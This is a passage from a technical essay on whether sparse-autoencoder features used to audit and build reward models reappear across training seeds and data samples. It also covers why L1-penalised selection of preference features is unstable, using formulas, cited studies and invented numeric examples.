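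Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim for SparseRM, that the selected directions capture fundamental features that stay stable when the input data change. As evidence, they used reward models to filter new training data for a chatbot. The chatbots trained with SparseRM scored between 0.3 and 1.2 points higher than those trained with a reward model that uses the full internal state, although that reward model was slightly more accurate on two of the three original tests. This suggests that the selected directions work a little better on unfamiliar answers. But the result covers only one fixed set of 256 latents, so it does not show whether the selection is stable. Testing that would require repeating the ranking on other pairs and counting how many of the 256 are selected again.

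## Whether the features come back when the autoencoder is retrained

Repeating SparseRM's ranking on new pairs would test only part of the method, because the dictionary would stay the same. Retraining the autoencoder on the same text with a different seed would produce a new dictionary, in which latent 13,277 would be unrelated to latent 13,277 in the old one. A reward model can select a feature again only if the new dictionary contains it.

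### Matching the latents of two dictionaries

Shuffling an autoencoder's latents along with their weights doesn't change what it computes, so researchers match latents by direction instead of by number. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for unit vectors is the inner product. It is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to a right angle. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.035 for two random directions in 512 dimensions.

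Most studies count two latents as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Latents hardly ever reach this threshold by chance, but it isn't strict. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, and only 49% of the squared length of one lies along the other.

The simplest way to find a latent's partner is to take its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. Two latents can then end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. An invented example with two latents in each dictionary shows how the results can differ:

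| Cosine | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

By nearest neighbour, A1 and A2 both match B1, so all of dictionary A seems to have come back. The Hungarian algorithm maximises total similarity, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.60 + 0.80 is more than 0.95 + 0.30. Only A2 then passes the threshold, and A1 is no longer matched to B1, which is nearly identical to it. Such conflicts seem to be rare in real dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods, and the two resulting sets of matched latents had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

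Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines which inputs activate it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, call a latent "shared" only if Hungarian matching pairs it with the same latent in the other autoencoder whether it compares encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions.

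With more than two seeds, each latent gets a reappearance rate. If $v_i$ is the latent's direction and the analyst trains $N$ further autoencoders, the rate is

$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(v_i,v^{(k)}_j\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

A latent with a match in 57 of 95 other dictionaries has a match rate of 0.60. Rates estimated from only a few seeds are unreliable. For example, a latent with a true match rate of 0.7 has a 49% chance of matching in both of two further runs, which would make it look perfectly stable.

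### How many latents come back

Published estimates of the share of features that come back after retraining range from 3% to more than 90%, largely because the autoencoders and the tests differ. Two papers from autumn 2026 add to the evidence. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders from three seeds at each of several settings on Pythia 70M, a small language model. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders on the output of text-embedding models, the closest published case to WIMHF.

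| Study | Source of the vectors | Latents | Test | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder match in one other seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder match in one other seed | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder match, averaged over 95 other seeds | About 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Decoder match in both of two other seeds | 64% |
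| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | 512 | Match in one other seed | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | 4,096 | Match in one other seed | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | 32,768 | Match in one other seed | 54.5% |

Some latents come back nearly every time the autoencoder is retrained, and others almost never do. Paulo and Belrose trained nine seeds on Pythia 160M and found about 35% of latents in one dictionary only. If every latent had the same chance of coming back in each run, say an average of 42%, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other runs, since $0.58^8$ is 0.013. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this split directly and found that 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% had one in at most 5%.

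If an auditor draws a feature list from the 52%, those features should reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. Retraining with a handful of extra seeds is enough to identify most of the latents that won't reappear.

Several training choices affect the shares. For example, allowing more latents to be active at once generally makes them less repeatable. The 64% in Lim and colleagues' row is for 64 active latents per input. The share fell to 56% with 128 and to 3% with 256. At 256, more than two thirds of the latents never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

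The effect of dictionary size is less clear than it looks in the table. Paulo and Belrose and Peng and colleagues both found less overlap between training runs when dictionaries were larger. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the percentage of latents that almost never came back after retraining fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 and rose from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia 160M.

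Training on more text makes features more likely to come back, up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues found that after 5 million tokens only 2% of latents had a strict match, although encoder and decoder matching agreed on the partner for 67% of latents. The early dictionary already had rough counterparts for most of the reference latents, and more text brought them closer. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of latents that almost never come back levelled off at about 8%.

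Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents for TopK autoencoders with well-chosen settings, and argue that researchers should report such a figure routinely. But an average of 0.80 is compatible with a split like the one above. For example, three quarters of the latents could match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.35.

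Most of these figures are probably too high for an audit's purposes. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues gave every run the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights varied. Lim and colleagues warn that a shared order likely makes latents easier to match. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. A full rerun of WIMHF on newly collected comparisons would change both the autoencoder's training data and the seed.

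### The latents that don't come back

A good description doesn't show that a latent will come back. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's paper responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well (0.87 out of 1), but its partner in the other seed had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the latents still got high-scoring descriptions, but few came back across seeds. An auditor who wants to rule out meaningless features should therefore check whether features come back, as well as checking their descriptions.

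In the ordinary GPT-2, the unstable latents were mostly minor ones. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Typical examples responded to words that begin with "Tro" or contain "wr". To test how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents four times as large. Removing the unstable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions.

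Unstable latents may still matter a lot to a reward model. The experiment measured reconstruction and next-token prediction, and a reward model can put a large weight on something that contributes little to either. The 2024 search for latents that affect reward turned up web addresses and repeated text, which are surface patterns of much the same kind. No one seems to have measured how much of a reward comes from unstable latents, although this would only require removing them and rescoring the answers.

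Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace that best captures the unstable directions of one dictionary captures those of dictionaries trained from other seeds almost as well. They suggest that the autoencoders often find the same region and divide it up differently. To test whether this could happen, they generated artificial data from 100 known directions, 80 of them unrestricted and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 unrestricted directions came back almost every time, while the other 20 had a reappearance rate of about 0.25, even though the dictionaries recovered their plane fairly well.

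In real GPT-2, the unstable directions spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, rather than lying in a plane. Any two regions of that size overlap a lot, so finding the region again is much weaker evidence than finding the same plane, and it doesn't give an auditor anything specific to name.

Lim and colleagues looked for statistics of a single dictionary that predict which latents are stable. The best predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Lim and colleagues had expected stable latents to be less crowded, since a crowded region leaves more ways to place a direction. A classifier that also used five other statistics, such as how often and how strongly a latent fires, ranked such pairs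 correctly 87% of the time. The same classifier worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, Lim and colleagues had to rescale the statistics to that model to reach 77%.

Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens, because a latent in a crowded region could match a neighbour of its true counterpart. Matched latents do fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates showed almost no correlation.

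Even matching latents can have different effects on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent from the internal state of an image model, then separately removed its match from an autoencoder trained with another seed, and compared the changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the model and layer. Of the pairs with encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, 59% to 89% passed.

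A formula in Li's paper helps explain why 0.7 is too low for this purpose. Let $c$ be the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the two latents' activations over many inputs, and $s$ the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. At the layer where the latents sit, the relative squared difference between what they add is

$$1+s^2-2s\,c\,\rho .$$

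The best case for given $c$ and $\rho$ is $s=c\rho$, which leaves $1-(c\rho)^2$. With $c=0.7$ and identical activation patterns, that is 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25. Meeting the limit requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Li used this quantity to predict the results of the full test, and the predictions were wrong for at most 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting on the main test images. The study covers image models, but an auditor could run the same test on a reward model by removing a latent and its match in turn and comparing how the scores change.

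### WIMHF's own check

Movva and colleagues tested WIMHF with two seeds on one dataset, HH-RLHF. For each latent in one run, they looked for the latent in the other run whose description was most similar, using the cosine between embeddings of the two descriptions. They report that a randomly chosen feature generally has a very similar counterpart, and print five pairs:

| Run A | Run B |
|---|---|
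| Asks for details instead of giving advice | Asks clarifying questions instead of informing |
| Questions the user's motives | Asks questions or expresses confusion |
| Gives no usable guidance for wrongdoing | Refuses advice on violence or murder |
| Refuses insulting or harmful content | Refuses harmful or offensive content |
| Gives no straightforward answer | Withholds substantive answers |

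The latents in each pair look alike, but three of the five pairs are about evading the question and the other two are about refusing harmful requests. Many wrong pairings would therefore look convincing too, such as one that swapped the partners of the first and last rows. The check shows that both runs found latents for evasion and for refusing harm, but not that the individual latents came back. Movva and colleagues don't report how many of the 32 did.

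They repeated the comparison with a different embedding model, replacing OpenAI's with the open model ModernBERT, again on HH-RLHF. One of the printed pairs of features matches "does not provide concrete instructions" for a harmful or rude action with "responds briefly without providing specific, detailed information". An auditor would read the first as caution and the second as unhelpfulness. If annotators rewarded both, the auditor would draw quite different conclusions from the two runs about what annotators value.

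A better check would run both autoencoders on the same held-out pairs and correlate their activations. It would have to ignore the sign of each correlation, because WIMHF's latents can be negative. A latent for "answers directly" in one run may come back as "asks for clarification" in the next, with its coefficient's sign reversed and its effect on the predictions unchanged. With only 32 latents, the auditor could print the full table of correlations and list the two effects on the win rate next to each pair of latents.

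I would still expect a 32-latent dictionary to be more repeatable than a large one.

 The table of results above points that way, with 91.8% of latents matching at 512 and 54.5% at 32,768. Peng and colleagues also offer a theory of why. Suppose that texts really are built from a long list of features, some much more common than others. They prove that, under certain conditions, a well-trained dictionary with room for $m$ latents contains every feature whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

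$$p_i\ \ge\ C\sum_{j>m}p_j ,$$

where the features are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. A feature has to be common compared with everything that doesn't fit. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, a dictionary 64 times as large has only about 8 times as many guaranteed features. Two seeds must agree on the guaranteed features and can differ on the rest, so the share they must agree on is higher in the smaller dictionary.

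At a rate of 91.8%, about 29 of WIMHF's 32 latents would come back. This is a guess, because the smallest dictionary Peng and colleagues tested was 16 times as large, and they trained on single texts instead of differences between answers. Small dictionaries also tend to merge features. In their dictionary of 4,096 latents, one latent responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, which a larger dictionary represents separately. A small preference dictionary could merge lists and length in the same way, and might do so in every run. We would then get the same feature each time without knowing whether people like the lists or the length.

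### What a downloaded dictionary hides

Every rerun of SparseRM reuses the dictionary that Liu and colleagues downloaded, and every rerun of SARM's reward training reuses the one that Zhang and colleagues froze.

Suppose a latent makes the list in 95 of 100 reruns that resample the comparisons but keep the same dictionary, and its reappearance rate is 0.30. Another team that trained its own autoencoder would have a 30% chance of getting a matching latent. If their ranking then picked it as often as the original one did, its chance of making their list would be 0.30 × 0.95, or about 29%. For a latent that also made the list in 95 of 100 reruns but had a reappearance rate of 0.98, the chance would be 93%.

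Downloading a second dictionary may not show whether the features come back. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, the team's published collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Its dictionaries for neighbouring layers may therefore resemble each other more than independent ones would. An auditor who can't train new autoencoders could at least compute each selected latent's crowding and treat isolated latents with suspicion.

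The L1 fit is convex, so if the features are fixed, it doesn't add any dependence on the seed. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that for logistic regression, among other models, the coefficients are unique as long as the feature columns are in "general position". This condition rules out identical columns, for example, which would let a coefficient of 0.6 go to either feature, or half to each, with the same loss and penalty. If the columns meet this condition and the selected set changes with the seed while the comparisons stay the same, the auditor should check the dictionary, how the seed splits the data, and whether the solver stopped too early.

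### Training for repeatable dictionaries

The easiest way to make the latents more stable is to use an older kind of autoencoder, which puts an L1 penalty on activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable in these autoencoders, compared with 52% in TopK autoencoders with about the same number of active latents. The L1 autoencoders reconstructed their inputs less accurately, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

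Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 penalty on the weights of a TopK autoencoder. By Paulo and Belrose's strict test, the share of live latents that came back in other seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, with 40 active latents per input, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they haven't compared their autoencoder with an ordinary one of that size.

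Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame the encoder. An ordinary autoencoder calculates all activations in a single step, and the results are often not the best ones for the current dictionary. Their method drops the encoder and solves a small optimisation problem for every input:

$$\min_{a\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert x-Va-b\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1 ,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the dictionary's directions. It then re-estimates the non-zero activations without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and updates the dictionary. Across vision and language models, the directions were 17.6% more consistent between seeds than the average of six kinds of autoencoder, and the activations 35.9% more consistent. In tests on artificial data, where the true directions are known, methods that were more consistent across seeds also tended to recover more of the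 truth.

Another approach is to train several ordinary autoencoders and keep the latents they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independent runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the internal states about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Some latents drifted towards lower reappearance rates during this training. The method still suits an audit well because it also produces the reappearance rates.

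An auditor could also avoid seeds by using principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, because these depend only on the data. But when Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder in WIMHF with principal components, an average of only 4.9 out of 32 features had descriptions that passed their check, compared with 19.6 for the autoencoder. Principal components also change more with the data. In the experiment with different text collections, Peng and colleagues could match at most 15% of them, and usually about 1%.

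### Comparing rewards instead of lists

Two dictionaries can give different lists of features even though the reward is the same. To see this, suppose the reward model projects the internal state $x$ onto each latent's direction $v_j$, as SparseRM does, and takes a weighted sum of the results. The weights and directions then combine into one vector:

$$r(x)=\sum_j w_j\,(v_j\cdot x)=\Big(\sum_j w_jv_j\Big)\cdot x=u\cdot x .$$

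The vector $u$ is the reward direction. It determines every score, whichever latents the analyst used to build it.

In an invented example, the internal state has two coordinates, one for lists and one for length. Two seeds produce these dictionaries:

| | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | "Lists", (1, 0) | "Organised detail", (0.8, 0.6) |
| Latent 2 | "Length", (0, 1) | "Long, without lists", (−0.6, 0.8) |
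| Weights | 0.8 and 0.6 | 1 and 0 |
| Features on the list | Lists, length | Organised detail |
| Reward direction | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |

If the chosen answer in a pair is ahead by 2 on lists and by 1 on length, the score gap is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 with seed A and 1 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = 2.2 with seed B. Both models predict the chosen answer with a probability of 90%, and they agree on every other pair too. Matching the latents would not have revealed the problem. "Lists" matches "organised detail" and "length" matches "long, without lists", both with a cosine of 0.8. By the usual threshold, every latent counts as having come back, even though length has a weight of 0.6 in one model and its match has a weight of zero in the other.

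More generally, if two dictionaries span the same subspace, they can express the same reward directions. An unpenalised fit would then give the same $u$ with either, provided the comparisons are enough to determine it. With an L1 penalty, the seed can change the reward itself, because the penalty depends on the dictionary. The weights for the same reward add up to 1.4 with seed A and to 1 with seed B, so the penalty is larger with seed A and the fit will shrink the reward more.

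SARM and WIMHF use activations instead of projections, so the sum depends on which latents are active. An active latent's activation changes as the input moves along its encoder direction $e_j$, and an inactive latent contributes nothing. The reward direction at a given answer is therefore the sum of $w_je_j$ over the active latents, and an auditor can average it over many answers. For WIMHF, the weights have to come from a joint regression on all latents, because the separate regressions count overlapping effects twice.

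The simplest comparison between two seeds is the cosine between their reward directions $u$ and $u'$. It gives equal importance to every direction, including those along which answers hardly ever differ. The alternative is to correlate the score gaps that the two models assign to the same pairs. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences between answers, the correlation is

$$\frac{u^\top\Sigma u'}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{u'^\top\Sigma u'}} .$$

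The vectors $u=(1,0)$ and $u'=(0.6,0.8)$ have a cosine of 0.6. If the variance of the answers is nine times as large along the first coordinate as along the second, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.91, and if the variances are swapped, it is 0.24. An auditor should report both the cosine and the correlation, because two rewards that correlate at 0.91 on existing answers can still train a chatbot to behave differently once training produces answers that vary in new ways.

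It is also possible to compare the subspaces that the selected latents span. If $P$ projects onto the subspace from one seed and $v'_1,\dots,v'_m$ are the selected directions from the other, the overlap is

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\lVert Pv'_j\rVert^2 .$$

In the example, the overlap is 1, although no latent has a match above 0.8. For unrelated subspaces, the overlap would be about the number of dimensions spanned divided by the total. That is 2% for 32 latents in WIMHF's 1,536 dimensions and 6% for 256 latents in a state with 4,096, so a high overlap in either case would be evidence that the subspaces are related. SARM's full dictionary has 16 times as many latents as the state has dimensions, so it almost certainly spans the whole space, and the overlap would be close to 1 whatever the autoencoder had learned.

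An auditor can use a reward direction to answer questions about named properties, even though the direction itself has no name. In the example, adding one unit of lists and changing nothing else raises the score by 0.8 with either seed, and adding one unit of length raises it by 0.6. Both models therefore reward lists, even though "lists" appears on only one of the two feature lists. For SARM, whose lower layers also change during reward training, the auditor should edit the actual answers and compare the scores.

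## Why an L1 penalty picks different features from similar data

An auditor can avoid the problem of retrained dictionaries by fixing the features in advance. Even then, a second set of pairs from the same annotators can produce a different list, mostly because features of answers are correlated.

### Features that usually occur together

In the earlier example with lists and length, changing two labels swapped the selected feature. A larger example shows how likely such a swap is. In each of 1,000 invented pairs, exactly one answer uses headings and exactly one uses bullet lists. In 960 pairs the same answer has both, and annotators choose that answer 672 times. In the other 40, one answer has the headings and the other has the lists. The two features have a correlation of 0.92, and only those 40 pairs can separate their effects on annotators' choices.

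The L1 penalty charges the same for a unit of either coefficient, so it gives no reason to prefer one feature. Let $k$ be the number of odd pairs that the answer with headings wins, and $p=(672+k)/1000$ its share of wins overall. Applying the entry rule for L1 fits shows that headings keep lists out of the model when

$$\frac{k}{40}\ \ge\ p-\beta .$$

With $\beta=0.15$ and $k=22$, the left side is 0.550 and the right side is 0.544, so the list contains only headings. If four of those labels change, reducing $k$ to 18, the list contains only bullet lists. When $k$ is 19 to 21, it contains both.

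If annotators have no preference between headings and lists, $k$ behaves like the number of heads in 40 coin tosses. With the other 960 pairs unchanged, the chances are:

| $\beta$ | Headings only | Lists only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| 0.10 | 13% | 13% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 4% | 92% |

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, describe the same behaviour in larger groups, where the lasso tends to keep one member and "does not care which one is selected". *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves a version of this result and also notes that the lasso selects the whole group at some penalty strengths and none of it at others.

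*The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) shows that with only two features, the lasso finds the right set as the amount of data grows, if the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate. With three features, the lasso may never find the right set, even with more data.

### When more data do not help

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso recovers the true features of a linear model as data accumulate. Let $C_{11}$ hold the correlations among the true features and $C_{21}$ those between the irrelevant features and the true ones. The requirement, which they call the irrepresentable condition, is

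$$\big|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_1)\,\big|<1\quad\text{for every irrelevant feature,}$$

where $w_1$ holds the true coefficients. To check it, predict an irrelevant feature from the true ones by linear regression, reverse the sign of each regression coefficient that belongs to a disliked feature, and add them up. The total has to lie between −1 and 1. If the condition fails, no choice of penalty makes the lasso reliable, however large the sample. A slightly stricter version, which keeps the total a fixed distance from the limits, is enough for success.

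Suppose annotators like answers that include an example and answers that give reasons, and these two features are uncorrelated. They don't care about length, but length has a correlation of 0.6 with each feature because longer answers more often have examples and reasons. These correlations add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails.

The reason is that the penalty shrinks coefficients as well as removing them. To see this, treat the score gap as something we can measure directly, with unlimited data, features of standard deviation 1 and true coefficients of 1. The fit minimises half the mean squared error plus $\beta\sum_j|w_j|$. A model with only the two true features would shrink each coefficient to $1-\beta$, which leaves $\beta$ of each effect unexplained. The covariance of length with this remainder is $0.6\beta+0.6\beta=1.2\beta$. Any feature above $\beta$ enters the model,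 so length enters at every penalty strength that leaves any feature in:

| $\beta$ | Examples | Reasons | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

For $\beta$ between 0.7 and 1.2, the list contains only length, the one feature that annotators ignore. Below 0.7, it contains all three features. No positive $\beta$ gives a list of just the two features that annotators use.

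Zhao and Yu simulated a similar case with 1,000 observations and a total of 4/3. The lasso selected the irrelevant feature first and never dropped it. When they reversed the sign of one true effect, the two contributions cancelled and the lasso could find the right set. The same would happen with the invented annotators if they liked examples but disliked reasons, because the total for length would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. So if two groups of annotators both ignore length, the lasso could still select length for one group and not the other, only because the groups disagree about reasons.

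Zhao and Yu also drew random correlation matrices and counted how often the condition held. With 32 features, the size of WIMHF's dictionary, it held in 83% of cases when four features were relevant, 22% with eight and 1.3% with sixteen. With 256 features, of which 64 were relevant, it held in none of 1,000 cases. Correlations between real features of answers aren't random, so these rates don't apply to them, but recovery gets harder as the number of relevant features grows.

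Preference labels are choices rather than measured score gaps, so the linear calculation only approximates the logistic one. *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression* (Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty, 2010) studies the logistic case to find which of many binary variables depend on each other. Its condition adds up absolute regression coefficients, so it covers every combination of signs. It also weights each observation by $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the true model's predicted probability. A preference pair predicted at 50% gets a weight of 0.25, and one predicted at 92% gets 0.07, so correlations in pairs with predictions near 50% matter most. When all effects are small, the weights are nearly equal and the linear calculation's 1.2 is about right.

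An auditor can't check either version directly, because both require knowing the true features. The auditor can instead treat the selected features as the true ones, use the fitted model to simulate new labels for the actual pairs, and run the selection again. If repeated runs rarely select the same set, the method probably couldn't have found that set even if it were correct.

### Accurate scores from a wrong list

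The theory of sparse preference learning sounds more encouraging. Yao and colleagues assume that $k$ of $d$ features have non-zero true coefficients and that the analyst has $n$ pairs. The error of an ordinary fit is then of order $d/n$. They prove that an L1 fit can achieve an error of order

$$\frac{k\log d}{n},$$

and that no method can do much better, since the lower limit is of order $k\log(d/k)/n$. With 2,048 features, ten of them relevant, $k\log d$ is about 76, so the L1 fit would need roughly 27 times fewer pairs than an ordinary fit if the constants were equal. This rate requires a "restricted eigenvalue" assumption, which prevents sparse combinations of features from nearly cancelling across the pairs. Without it, the proven rate is the slower $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$.

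The error in these results is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[(\hat w-w^*)\cdot d_i\big]^2 ,$$

the average squared mistake in the reward difference on the observed pairs. It doesn't measure whether the fit kept the right features. In the example with examples, reasons and length, this error is $2.14\beta^2$. At $\beta=0.1$ that is 0.021, about 1% of the variance of the true score gaps, although a third of the list is wrong. If $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as Yao and colleagues recommend, the error falls in proportion to $1/n$, and length stays on the list at every sample size.

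Under the restricted eigenvalue assumption, Yao and colleagues also bound the error in the coefficients themselves. With enough data, this bound rules out missing a feature whose true coefficient is large, but it still allows small coefficients on irrelevant features, such as the 0.07 for length. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) points out more generally that neither consistent estimation nor consistent selection implies the other.

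The constants in the bound are also large. A model that gives every answer a score of zero has an error of at most 1, so the bound is useful only when it is below 1. With the values that Yao and colleagues give for score gaps between −1 and 1, ten relevant features out of 2,048 and 95% confidence, that takes about 590,000 pairs. Their main dataset, rm-static, has 76,300. The theory helps describe how the error changes with $k$, $d$ and $n$, but it can't guarantee the accuracy of a particular fit on data of this size.

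Their experiments are better evidence that the penalty helps in practice. Besides fitting the last layer alone, they trained whole language models with an L1 penalty on the last layer's weights. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Language model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, L1 | SHP, no penalty | SHP, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 60.5 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
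| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

The gains are between 0.8 and 1.3 points. They may be slightly overstated, because the L1 columns show the best average among 13 penalty strengths. The two datasets are quite different, since people wrote the answers in SHP and language models wrote those in rm-static.

When Yao and colleagues trained only the last layer, the share of weights kept on SHP rose from 4.2% with 800 pairs to 7.2% with 3,200, much as it did on rm-static. They repeated each setting five times but don't report how many of the same weights were kept across runs, so the five runs could have reached the higher accuracy with quite different sets of weights.

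### How the penalty strength changes the list

In those last-layer fits, Yao and colleagues set $\beta$ to $0.5/\sqrt n$. Suppose an irrelevant feature is uncorrelated with the others, and its differences between answers have a standard deviation of 1. It enters the model at the first step if half its average difference exceeds $\beta$ in absolute value. The standard error of half the average difference is also $0.5/\sqrt n$, so the feature has about a 32% chance of entering, whether there are 800 pairs or 80,000. The inputs in their experiments need not have this spread, so the actual chance could be very different.

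With 2,000 such features, a penalty of one standard error would let in about 630, two would let in about 90, and four would usually let in none. A penalty of four standard errors also excludes relevant features with weak effects.

Zou proves that this problem doesn't go away with more data. In a linear model with a fixed number of features, if $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the probability of selecting exactly the right set stays below a constant less than 1, even when the irrepresentable condition holds. Consistent selection requires $\beta$ to shrink more slowly, which makes the coefficient estimates less accurate.

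The theorem by Ravikumar and colleagues gives a penalty large enough for selection, but that penalty is too large to use directly. With 32 features, 10,000 pairs and a total of at most 0.5 in the theorem's condition, even the smallest penalty allowed would exclude a yes-or-no feature unless the answer that had the feature won about 95% of pairs.

*lassopack* (2019), a software package for penalised regression, can choose the penalty by cross-validation, by theoretical values designed to exceed the noise, or by information criteria, which penalise each extra feature. Its documentation recommends choosing between these methods according to whether the aim is prediction or finding the right model. Most analysts probably use cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data, measures its prediction error on the rest, and picks the penalty $\beta$ with the lowest average error.

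*On Cross-Validated Lasso* (Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov, 2016) proves that choosing the penalty by cross-validation gives nearly the best possible rates for both prediction error and coefficient error. But the best penalty for prediction is usually too weak for selection. Raising $\beta$ removes irrelevant features but also shrinks the coefficients of relevant ones, and this shrinkage soon reduces accuracy more than keeping a few irrelevant features with tiny coefficients would.

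In a linear model with five strong relevant features and 500 irrelevant ones, all uncorrelated, the penalty with the lowest expected prediction error is about 1.95 standard errors. It keeps all five relevant features and, on average, 26 irrelevant ones. Raising the penalty to 3.5 standard errors cuts the average number of irrelevant features to 0.2 but more than doubles the avoidable prediction error. Choosing the penalty by prediction error would therefore select about 31 features on average, even with unlimited validation data.

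Yu and Feng (2013), in *Modified Cross-Validation for Penalized High-Dimensional Linear Regression Models*, also attribute the excess features mainly to shrinkage. Their remedy is to remove its cost from the comparison. If the features are uncorrelated and have standard deviation 1, shrinkage adds about $\beta^2$ to the validation error for each selected feature, so their simpler criterion is

$$\text{validation error}-\beta^2\times\text{number of selected features}.$$

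In their simulations, ordinary cross-validation kept many irrelevant features, while the modified version worked well across a wide range of correlations. The review *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) describes a similar option: use the lasso for a first selection, then choose among the features it keeps in a second fit.

Cross-validation also makes the list depend on the seed, because different random splits of the pairs can favour different penalties. To see how the comparisons affect the selection, an auditor should fix the fold assignment or the penalty, and publish the list at several penalty strengths. Readers could then see, for example, whether length enters first and stays in, which they couldn't learn from a single list that includes length.

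### Elastic net, adaptive lasso and grouping

Zou and Hastie's elastic net adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty:

$$\beta\sum_j|w_j|+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 .$$

The L1 penalty is the same for one coefficient of 1 as for two of 0.5. The squared penalty is half as large for the two, so the fit tends to divide an effect between similar features. Zou and Hastie prove that the difference between two coefficients of the same sign is at most proportional to $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}/\lambda$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. In the example with headings and lists, adding a squared penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ to the L1 penalty with $\beta=0.15$ raises the chance of keeping both features from 36% to more than 99%.

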